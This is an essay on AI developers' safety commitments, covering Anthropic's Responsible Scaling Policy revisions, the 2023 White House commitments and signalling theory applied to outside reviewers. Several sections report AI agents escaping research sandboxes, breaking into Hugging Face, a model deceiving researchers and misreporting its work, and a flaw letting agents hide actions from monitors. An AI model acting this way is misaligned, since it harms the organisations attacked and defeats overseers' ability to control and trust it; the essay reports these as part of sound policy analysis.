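# Surrendering discretion as a signal of AI developers' commitment to safety

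## Promises a developer can later revise

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. For each new model, a developer decides whether to train it and whether to continue as it grows more capable. The developer also decides whether its staff may use the model internally, often before customers have heard of it, and whether to release it, to whom, and with what safeguards. These decisions also affect people outside the company. A sufficiently capable model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a thief who copied its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could run it without safeguards.

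Most of the large developers have published a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. These frameworks usually consist of if-then rules: if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain protections in place before going further. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months, according to Anthropic's (2026) review of its own framework. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks by law, in some cases with penalties, but developers still write their own.

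Outsiders see little of the decisions. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, internal experts draft a risk assessment, other staff criticise it, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The public gets a redacted version. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that a company may withhold details of how it protects its weights for security reasons, and may lack the authority to publish what it has shared with governments or other companies. Other obstacles are harder to excuse. The same researchers found that companies often remove documents from their websites or place them several layers deep.

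An outsider who wants to know how a company will behave has to rely heavily on its promises, but a company can make a promise sincerely and later have reason to break it. Suppose a company announces that it will stop training if its safeguards fall behind. At first the promise requires almost no sacrifice, because the safeguards are good enough for the models it has. The company benefits at once, because researchers who care about safety want to work there and lawmakers worry a little less. When the safeguards fall behind two years later, the company has already collected those benefits, and a pause would leave its computers idle and let rivals pull ahead. To use invented figures, if the pause would cost $5 billion and the embarrassment of backing out would cost $1 billion, the company will pause only if it values keeping its word, or the safety gained by pausing, at more than $4 billion.

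Economists call this problem time inconsistency, in which the plan that looked best when somebody made it no longer looks best when the time comes to carry it out. Even a company that cared only about safety could break its promise to stop if it came to believe that stopping would hand the lead to someone more careless. An outsider who can foresee that a developer might change its mind, whether for profit or for safety, will discount the promise from the start.

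### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic keeps the successive editions of its Responsible Scaling Policy online, so readers can follow one promise from beginning to end. In the first edition, effective 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels used for dangerous pathogens. It placed Claude 2, its current model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Anthropic wrote that it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models outpaced its ability to meet the safety procedures for the relevant level. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic called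 this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

Under the pledge, Anthropic would test for dangerous capabilities every three months, and also each time a model's "effective compute" (a measure of training effort that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power) grew fourfold. It aimed to have the tests trigger early, with a sixfold margin, so that a model would not pass a threshold between tests. If a test was triggered before the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic would stop training until they were, or until closer analysis showed that the test had been too cautious. It also undertook to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, it refused to include other companies' language models in the baseline for judging the danger of its own, because doing so would invite a "race to the bottom".

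Anthropic's commitment had escape routes from the beginning, meaning lawful or practical ways to do what the commitment was supposed to prevent. Anthropic reserved the right to loosen the restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and said it would do so only in consultation with governments. The board of directors' ordinary power to amend the policy at any time mattered more. The board had to publish a change before acting on it and first consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic had set up as an independent check on the company, but it did not need the trust's consent.

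Anthropic used that power a year later. The second edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the pause in a narrower form. Anthropic would stop training a model that matched or exceeded one needing ASL-3 security if that security was not ready. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could now approve interim measures offering the same level of assurance, and Anthropic expected that anything stronger "should rarely be necessary". Anthropic also changed its position on rivals. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own addition to the world's risk would then be small. It would then acknowledge the overall danger openly and press the US government to regulate. This provision was also in a footnote, and it fits poorly with the 2023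 footnote.

Anthropic (2026) also lists, in the revision log on its website, where it fell short in the policy's first year. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one domain the staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in each case, which is plausible for the three-day delay. It then lengthened the interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. Its reasons were sensible, since rushing makes tests worse and nobody could calculate the margin with confidence, but Anthropic was rewriting a standard it had missed.

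Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March Anthropic withdrew its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. It recorded this change in the policy document's changelog but left it out of the summary on its website. In mid-May it widened the class of sophisticated insiders that ASL-3 security did not have to withstand. Later that month it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, because it could not rule out that the model would help novices build biological weapons. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published by the news site Obsolete, pointed out that the company had reached ASL-3 without the detailed ASL-4 warning tests it had once promised to have by then. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, since changes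 required the board's approval. Anthropic also said that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the central pledge, opening, as the 2024 edition had, with a "public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The release of Opus 4 is also the best evidence that the pledge affected what Anthropic did. Anthropic could not show that the model was below the capability threshold, so it acted as if the model had crossed it. Anthropic also says the policy led it to develop better classifiers, the programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers.

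### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general pledge to pause. Anthropic now separated what it planned to do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It put the demanding standards in the second group and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

An appendix keeps part of the old rule, with conditions. Anthropic will delay development if it has, or is about to have, a model capable of doubling the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level of capability has strong safety measures and it needs time to match them. When the evidence about competitors is unclear, which Anthropic expects to be common,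 it will use its own judgment. Anthropic replaced the old rule with a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

One of Anthropic's reasons was that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic also said its thresholds had turned out to be unclear. Because models passed the quick biology tests, it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high, and a laboratory trial had not settled the matter. It added that the US government had shown little interest in regulation, and that some of the safeguards the higher levels seemed to require were beyond any single company. The research institute RAND had described its top security standard,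 meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but chose not to because that would have defeated the purpose.

Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge, and quoted a board member who contrasted the new flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Futurism suggested that the company might be following its rivals, and quoted Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who had told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, was more divided. It argued that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow in practice, and it welcomed the roadmap and the risk reports while noting that both still rest largely on self-reporting. It also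 raised the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments and offer nothing in return.

Anthropic's argument may well be right, but outsiders can't infer its motives from the argument, because a company worried only about losing customers could have published the same one. The timing also closely fits time inconsistency. Anthropic reports that it met ASL-3 "at reasonable costs", warns that this may not hold at higher levels, and says that it restructured the policy before reaching them. It kept the promise while doing so was manageable and withdrew it before the more demanding requirements applied. A company protecting its revenue would be expected to do this, but so would one that had sincerely concluded that pausing alone would do no good.

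In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. Pausing had previously been required, but was now optional. By 8 July Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, the fifth edition in under five months.

Then, in the summer, the company did pause some of its training, as did OpenAI, after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Fortune (2026) reported that some in the industry credited a recent open letter for the pauses. The letter, whose signatories included leaders of both companies, asked the government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if needed. A popular commentator who posts as Roon suggested that next time they should "do it proactively". The pauses show that a developer may stop without a pledge obliging it to. But each company decided for itself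 when and how much to pause, and it could decide differently next time.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Anthropic at least published its changes, so readers could compare one version with the next. For many other promises, outsiders cannot tell whether the company has kept them. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities before release, guarding model weights and reporting publicly on what models can and cannot do. Nobody set up a mechanism to monitor whether the companies kept them.

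To find out what had become of these eight commitments, Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the text, and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point only if its own published documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies, including Meta, scored zero.

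A zero in those scores means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company with excellent security that disclosed nothing about it would score the same as one with no security. Only one of the eight commitments obliged companies to publish anything, and some of the companies scored on weight security largely do not build their own models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge much of this, and add that nobody can tell from public information whether signing changed how the companies behaved. They recommend that future commitments specify what would count as fulfilment, fit the company's actual business, and oblige it to report what it has done. Such reports could let outsiders detect a broken promise, but would not let them prevent a company from revising one.

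### Surrendering discretion

Discretion is the freedom to decide a matter by one's own judgment when it arises. A developer surrenders discretion when it gives up part of that freedom through a binding commitment, an arrangement that it cannot undo alone or can undo only at a substantial loss. Anthropic's 2023 pledge sounded firm but hardly qualifies, because the company's own board could remove it and the main penalty was criticism. A binding commitment is not necessarily a good one, since a company can bind itself to something useless, and some argue that rigid pledges are unwise in a field that changes this fast.

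Developers can surrender discretion over a decision, or over what other people learn about it:

- **Enforceable pledges.** A court, a regulator or a state attorney general can act against the company if it breaks its word.
- **Vetoes.** A person or body other than the company's management has formal power to delay or stop a release.
- **Outside access.** Independent evaluators or government testers examine a model before its release, or work inside the company with access to its systems and records. They may have no power to stop anything, but the company no longer controls everything that others know.
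- **Free speech for staff.** The company gives up contracts and practices that keep current or former employees quiet, among them the non-disparagement agreement, by which a person promises not to criticise a company, even truthfully.

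## How giving up a decision can reveal a developer's intentions

A careful developer and a careless one can publish the same promise, so outsiders can't tell them apart by reading it. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1950s, mostly in price bargaining, job applications and crises between governments. Their work suggests that outsiders can learn something from what a company gives up, but only under conditions that many expensive gestures do not meet.

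### Why a bargainer would bind himself

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagined a man who wants to buy a house. The seller knows it is worth $20,000 to him, so she has no reason to believe him when he says he will pay no more than $16,000. Suppose he then makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will lose $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. The bet makes his statement true, so the seller can only take the $16,000 or lose the sale.

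A buyer binds himself to get a better price, but a safety commitment is closer to what Schelling called a promise, which people need when one of them acts last and would have a reason to cheat. Schelling pointed out that textbooks list the right to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. This right helps the corporation because few people would lend money to a company they could not take to court. A frontier developer also acts last, since it collects the benefits of a safety promise before it has to keep that promise.

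Schelling also described how such arrangements can fail. The seller could find the third person and offer a small sum to cancel the bet. Loopholes weaken a commitment if the other side can see them, so he advised leaving as little room as possible for judgment in carrying it out. He gave the example of the American agency that ran Marshall Plan aid, which announced in 1950 that it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to the others. The plan was hard to believe because the agency had not settled the base amounts, so nobody could check afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything. He added that giving up flexibility is pointless unless the other side can see and understand what one has done.

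### Which sacrifices are informative

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked when a costly act separates one kind of person from another. In his example, less productive workers produce 1 unit of value and more productive workers produce 2, but an employer can't tell them apart before hiring. Each unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. More productive workers get the education because they spend 0.75 to gain 1, while less productive workers don't because they would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain. The employer's guess about each group is therefore correct. If education cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

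The same condition applies to a developer. An expensive safety measure is informative only if a careless company would find it less worthwhile than a careful one would.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways a government can make its signals credible. It can sink costs by doing something expensive now, such as mobilising troops, or it can tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it fails to follow through, for instance because voters would punish a leader who backed down. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Real acts often combine the two kinds of signal. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) points out that mobilising troops costs money whatever happens and also raises the chance of winning, which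 changes what the government will want to do later. In Slantchev's model, which includes both effects, bluffing is possible.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, completed the scheme by classifying costs according to whether the sender incurs them now or later and whether they depend on what the sender does afterward. This adds two more kinds, installment costs and reducible costs. The Georgetown University think tank CSET has applied all four kinds to AI, and the last column of the table draws on its examples.

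| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does keeping one's word save money? | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Building facilities to test models |
| Installment | Later | No | Verifying AI systems year after year |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, the sender recovers some of the cost | Investing in models that people can interpret |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only for breaking its word | Committing publicly to test models |

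A public commitment belongs in the last row only to the extent that breaking it would hurt the developer. Quek's experiments suggest that small penalties, such as the criticism Anthropic faced for dropping its pledge to pause, add little credibility. Sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made a signal more credible than a costless one only when they were high. Reducible costs helped even when they were low.

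Sunk costs are also a weaker signal when an untrustworthy party has more to gain from being trusted. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, considered how the United States might reassure its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Both a restrained government and an aggressive one would benefit if rivals relaxed, but the aggressive one would benefit more because it would also gain the chance to dominate them later. It would therefore accept any sunk cost that the restrained one would. They add that intentions can change as leaders come and go, or as power comes within reach. A government that is sincere when it makes the sacrifice may therefore still be dangerous ten years later.

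Their case is more extreme than a company's, because a state that dominated all others could ignore anyone who wanted to punish it, while a company would still face courts and customers. The reasoning still applies to companies, but less strongly. A hasty developer may have more to gain than a careful one from persuading lawmakers not to regulate it, and a developer's managers, owners and finances can change from one model to the next.

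### OpenAI's pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI made two decisions that fit the theory's description of a sunk cost fairly well. One was to pause training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, Associated Press). This was its second pause in a few months. The first followed the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, and during it OpenAI kept smaller training runs going while its largest planned ones stayed on hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

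During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to the company's account, quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, tightened its monitoring and restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping.

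On 28 September, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers in internal tests and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it reported its work to users.

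These decisions probably cost OpenAI a good deal. In August, it had already complained that tighter security in its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no figure, but idle computers and a delayed flagship launch are expensive for any company at the frontier.

OpenAI's decision to hold off on releasing its new model is weak evidence of a commitment to safety, because a company that cared only about its business might well have done the same. Customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain on a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and stopping it from being lazy, which sounds at least partly like a question of product quality. The announcement also came the day before AI executives were due to meet President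 Trump in Washington, when a reputation for restraint was unusually useful. None of this means that OpenAI was insincere.

As after its summer pause, the company also stayed free to decide differently next time. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the release of the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. That model may have been much better behaved, but the September decision didn't settle what standard it had to meet. OpenAI did risk some of its reputation by speaking of an "extremely high bar", and it would look foolish if it released a model that plainly fell short, but OpenAI itself sets the bar. As with the Marshall Plan announcement, outsiders cannot check whether the company has met its condition for restarting training, which is that it should feel confident.

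Suppose instead that OpenAI had agreed in August that, after any escape by a research model, training could resume only once a named outside evaluator had verified the repairs. It would then have given up the September decision before knowing how long the resulting delay would be. A company that expected many escapes, or that planned to cut corners on repairs, would have expected the agreement to delay it much more than a company that expected few. OpenAI had outside reviewers at the time, but training could resume without their verification. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them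 it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards. On 22 October, three weeks after training had restarted, the two organisations said they had not verified the fixes.

### An illustrative model

A small model with invented figures shows how a binding arrangement can separate careful developers from hasty ones, and how it can stop doing so. In the model, outsiders cannot tell a careful developer from a hasty one. Each developer can give an independent reviewer the power to block its releases. The careful developer expects the reviewer to block 5% of its planned releases, and the hasty one expects 40%, because it plans to release more models that are not ready. Each blocked release costs the developer $2 billion. Outsiders trust any developer that binds itself this way, and their trust is worth $300 million per planned release, perhaps through easier hiring and lighter regulation.

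The careful developer's expected cost of binding itself is 5% of $2 billion, or $100 million per planned release. Because this is less than $300 million, it binds itself. The hasty developer does not, because its expected cost would be 40% of $2 billion, or $800 million. Outsiders who initially thought the developer was equally likely to be careful or hasty can now be certain which it is, as long as the figures hold.

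The power to block is rarely so clean. Let *e* be the chance of escape, meaning that the developer gets around a refusal. Let *d* be the chance of deference, meaning that the reviewer accepts the developer's judgment in a case they would otherwise have blocked. (Reviewers have several reasons to defer, among them dependence on the developer for information.) A block then takes effect only if the reviewer does not defer and the developer does not escape, so the expected cost of binding becomes

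cost = (chance of a block) × $2 billion × (1 − *e*) × (1 − *d*).

| Chance of escape (*e*) | Chance of deference (*d*) | Cost to careful developer | Cost to hasty developer | Who binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $100m | $800m | Careful only |
| 0.2 | 0 | $80m | $640m | Careful only |
| 0 | 0.6 | $40m | $320m | Careful only |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | $32m | $256m | Both |

If the hasty developer has a 20% chance of escaping its commitment, binding itself still costs $640 million and earns only $300 million of trust. If instead the reviewer defers to the developer 60% of the time, the cost is $320 million, which is still slightly too much. With both weaknesses, the cost falls to $256 million, so the hasty developer binds itself too. Outsiders who see a developer bind itself are then back to even odds on whether it is hasty.

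With these figures, the hasty developer stays out only while (1 − *e*)(1 − *d*) is above 0.375. If the reviewer defers 60% of the time, an escape chance of just over 6% is enough for it to join. So the legal terms could seem reasonably tight and the reviewer's record tolerable when each is examined alone, even though the arrangement no longer distinguishes between developers.

Outsiders might eventually notice and stop rewarding developers for binding themselves. If the reward fell below $256 million, the hasty developer would stop binding itself and the signal would recover some of its value. Spence relied on this sort of learning, with employers finding out how productive their workers are and adjusting what they pay. Learning is harder for outsiders in frontier AI because there are only a few developers, and when a reviewer lets a risky model through and no disaster follows, nobody may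 ever learn that the reviewer should have blocked it.

The model also assumes that both companies gain equally from trust, which Patell and Guest's argument gives reason to doubt. If trust were worth $900 million to the hasty developer, say because the company would otherwise face much closer scrutiny, the developer would bind itself even with no escape and no deference.

An arrangement that no longer separates careful developers from hasty ones may still do some good. In the last row of the table, the reviewer effectively blocks 12.8% of the releases the hasty developer wants, far below 40%. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating commitment from signalling, which earlier scholars had often confused. A company can be under a real constraint even when accepting it reveals nothing about the company's intentions. The constraint also still applies if a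 careful company later becomes hasty.

### False alarms and unpublished terms

Suppose the reviewer, who so far has blocked only releases that deserved it, also mistakenly blocks 12% of those that should pass. The reviewer would then block 5% of the careful developer's releases plus 12% of the other 95%, or 16.4% in all, costing the developer $328 million. That is more than trust is worth to the developer, so it no longer binds itself. The hasty developer would pay $944 million and doesn't bind itself either. An outsider who took a refusal to bind as proof of haste would be wrong about the careful developer.

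A modest escape route can make the careful developer willing to bind itself again. If developers can get around a refusal 20% of the time, the careful developer's cost falls to $262 million, while the hasty developer's is still $755 million, more than trust is worth. Whether an exit weakens the signal therefore depends on how accurate the reviewer is and how far the hasty developer's cost exceeds the value of trust. This doesn't settle whether binding is wise for safety, since a mistaken refusal may also delay something useful.

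Unpublished terms do more damage, because outsiders then cannot tell which row of the table a developer is in. If they trust every developer that announces an independent reviewer, a hasty developer can announce a weak arrangement and get the same reward as a careful developer that accepted strict terms. If they instead think there is only a one-in-four chance that the terms are strict, and cut the reward in proportion to $75 million, the careful developer loses $25 million on every planned release, because strict terms cost it $100 million. Schelling warned of this waste, in which someone gives up flexibility but nobody can see that they have.

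If a developer publishes the contract, outsiders can learn most of what they need to know about escape. Deference is harder to judge from a document, so they would also need a record of how often the reviewer objected and what happened next. Some of that record may have to stay secret for security reasons, but the developer could publish the number of objections and overrides without revealing anything about its models.

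### Six questions for any arrangement

The figures above are invented, and nobody can measure *e* or *d* precisely for a real company. An outsider can still estimate whether each is large or small by asking the following questions.

1. **Which decision does the developer hand over?** Power over public release does not cover training or internal use. OpenAI's September incident happened in a research environment, where a reviewer who could only block releases would have had no say.

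2. **Who holds the decision, and who appoints and pays them?** A reviewer whom the company can replace, or who needs its next contract, has more reason to defer. The holder may also be willing to release the company from its commitment, as the third person in Schelling's example might have cancelled the bet.

3. **What can they see?** Reviewers who rely on the company's own summary of its tests must largely take its word. If they respond to poor information by blocking whatever they can't assess, they will raise more false alarms.

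4. **What happens if they stay silent?** If a release goes ahead unless someone objects, an overworked or timid reviewer approves it by doing nothing. If it needs explicit approval, the reviewer has to take a position, and the developer bears the cost of their delays.

5. **How can the developer change the arrangement?** If Anthropic's board had needed outside consent to amend its 2023 pledge, or had been obliged to give long notice, the same escape would have been slower and more visible.

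6. **Who can enforce it?** A right that only the reviewer holds is worth little if they would rather not use it. Enforcement is more likely if a regulator, a court or an injured outsider can also act, because the developer then can't end the matter by settling with one person.

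## The cost of being bound, and commitments with conditions or exits

A careful developer may refuse to bind itself if it expects the reviewer to make too many mistakes. The rule itself can also be wrong, and a developer that agreed to it years earlier would still have to follow it. This risk is the main reason to keep discretion, and people who want AI companies to be cautious have cited it as often as people who don't.

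### The case for keeping discretion

Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, supported safety frameworks but warned that current ones could look ill-conceived within a year or two. They are written for models that do not exist yet, and the worst dangers may be ones nobody has thought of. Karnofsky had helped develop the idea of such frameworks in 2023. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

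The incidents of 2026 partly support his warning. A contract from 2024 that covered only public releases would not have applied to the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during internal testing.

Other industries can write firm rules because they know what they are guarding against. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) gives the example of nuclear regulators, who estimate the chance of one kind of accident, damage to the reactor core. Drug regulators measure a medicine's effects on health indicators they chose in advance. He thinks AI could take decades to reach that stage, and that some questions may have no good answer until dangerous systems already exist. He therefore recommends that companies treat a safety framework like a new software product, publishing a rough version and then improving it. If a court could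 enforce every version, a company's lawyers would have good reason to make the first one vague.

A firm pledge may also make a company stop at the wrong time. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous one would behave. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two would be far more useful now.

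Rivals are a further difficulty. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. Karnofsky had suggested in 2024 that early commitments include an "escape clause", which would let a company stop complying if someone who ignored the rules was close to building a more capable model. Anthropic added a provision of this kind to its policy a month after his suggestion. The argument about rivals is strong for pauses but much weaker for other commitments, such as security. Karnofsky points out that poor security also helps careless rivals, because they can steal a model and run it with few precautions.

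Finally, a strict rule can push a company to interpret it loosely. Karnofsky doubts that anyone will ever be able to completely rule out that a model has a dangerous ability. A company that promised to stop unless it could do so would have to stop almost everything, or persuade itself that weak evidence was good enough. Anthropic faced a mild version of this choice when its biology tests became inconclusive. One reason it gave for rewriting its policy was the temptation to define its higher safety levels conveniently. A strict promise may therefore protect people less than a looser one that the company would interpret honestly.

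These arguments show that somebody must be able to change the rules, but not that it has to be the developer. A regulator can revise a mistaken threshold, and an outside reviewer can judge whether a rival is about to take the lead. Karnofsky expected voluntary commitments to be replaced by regulation stricter than companies would choose for themselves. Until then, he suggested that critics look at how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the open questions it has listed. Anthropic does well on the first measure, but a company backing away from its commitments would also revise its framework often.

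### An override at a price

Central banks face a similar choice between credibility and flexibility. A government that promises low inflation may later be tempted to create more inflation than people expect, because this briefly raises employment. Workers and firms foresee the temptation and raise wages and prices in advance, so inflation rises with no gain in employment.

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed handing the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In his model, society wants to minimise

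loss = (employment gap)² + χ × (inflation gap)²,

where each gap is the distance from the level society wants and χ is the importance of inflation relative to employment. Society appoints someone who uses a larger weight, χ + ε. People then expect less inflation, but the banker also does too little for employment when something unexpected happens, such as a jump in the price of oil. Rogoff showed that the best ε is above zero but not infinite. Society should choose someone stricter than itself, though not a fanatic.

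*Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann, 1992) adds an exit by letting the government override the banker at a cost fixed in advance. After a small shock, overriding isn't worthwhile, so the banker decides freely. After a large one it would be, so the banker moves policy just far enough toward what the government wants to prevent an override. Lohmann found that the best cost is also positive but finite, because free overrides would make the government's promise empty again, while ruling them out would leave society with Rogoff's inflexible banker.

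A release rule could work similarly. An outside reviewer, more cautious than the company, could refuse a release. The company's board could override the refusal only by publishing its decision with the reviewer's objections and paying a sum, fixed in advance, to someone the company does not control.

The invented figures from the earlier model (block rates of 5% and 40%, $2 billion per block, and trust worth $300 million per planned release) show how much the price of an override matters. Suppose that one block in ten now comes at a desperate moment and costs $50 billion. A developer pays for an override whenever it costs less than accepting the block.

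| Price of an override | Cost to careful developer | Cost to hasty developer | Who binds | Which blocks hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5bn | $25m | $200m | Both | None |
| $1bn | $50m | $400m | Careful only | None |
| $3bn | $105m | $840m | Careful only | Ordinary ones |
| No override allowed | $340m | $2,720m | Neither | Nobody is bound |

Without an override, even the careful developer rejects the rule, because one badly timed block could ruin it. With an override priced at $3 billion, only the careful developer accepts the rule, and nine in ten blocks hold. At $1 billion, the rule still reveals which developer is careful, but it no longer stops any releases, because both developers would rather pay than wait.

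In Lohmann's model of central banks, the government overrides the banker when the country would otherwise suffer badly, whereas an AI company would override its commitment when its own interests would suffer badly. The emergency might be a cyberattack that only the new model can stop, or a rival's product launch. A financial penalty for overriding would be the same in both cases, so the rule would also have to state which emergencies justify an override and let someone else check the company's claim afterwards.

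The other problem is that a reviewer who expects to be overridden may give way first, as Lohmann's banker does. Outsiders would then see a release without an override, and could not tell whether the reviewer had approved the model or given way. The reviewer should therefore put an opinion on record before discussing it with the company.

Anthropic's 2024 exit clause partly matched this design, because the company promised to be open about using it. But Anthropic would have faced no fixed penalty for using the clause and would have decided for itself whether the condition had been met.

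### "We will if the others do"

A company can also make its promise depend on what its rivals do. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' commitments, recommends this for measures that would be useful if every frontier developer took them but costly and ineffective if only one did. Under its recommendation, the company would commit to act if it gets assurance that the others will too, and would explain what counts as assurance.

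Anthropic came close to such a commitment in June 2026, when it wrote that it expected to slow down or pause for a while if its closest rivals verifiably did the same. This is a prediction about its own behaviour, which is weaker than a promise. As Felstead recounts, the assurance Anthropic described would require several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also need to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

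A promise has a lower expected cost when its condition is harder to meet. If each of five rivals had an 80% chance of joining, independently of the others, all five would join only about a third of the time. If the chance of everyone joining were 2%, a pause that would cost $5 billion would have an expected cost of $100 million, which a hasty company might gladly pay for the publicity. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this complaint about Anthropic's statement, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept" because at least one rival will always refuse. A company can answer the complaint by spending money or political effort to help bring the condition about, for instance by helping to build the means of verification.

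Verification that the others have stopped would be enough only if each company would prefer to stop along with them and continues because it fears being the only one to stop. A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute calls this case "Trust", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The preprint distinguishes it from "Preemption", in which both sides race, and "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the laggard rushes to catch up. Journalists often describe the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company would rather continue even if it knew the others had stopped, so conditional promises to stop would fail exactly when their conditions were met, unless breaking them carried a penalty.

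That proof would be hard to get. The same article compares a limit on AI progress with Cold War arms treaties, which restricted things the other side could detect, such as missiles and nuclear tests in the atmosphere. But from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks just like one where it is answering users' questions.

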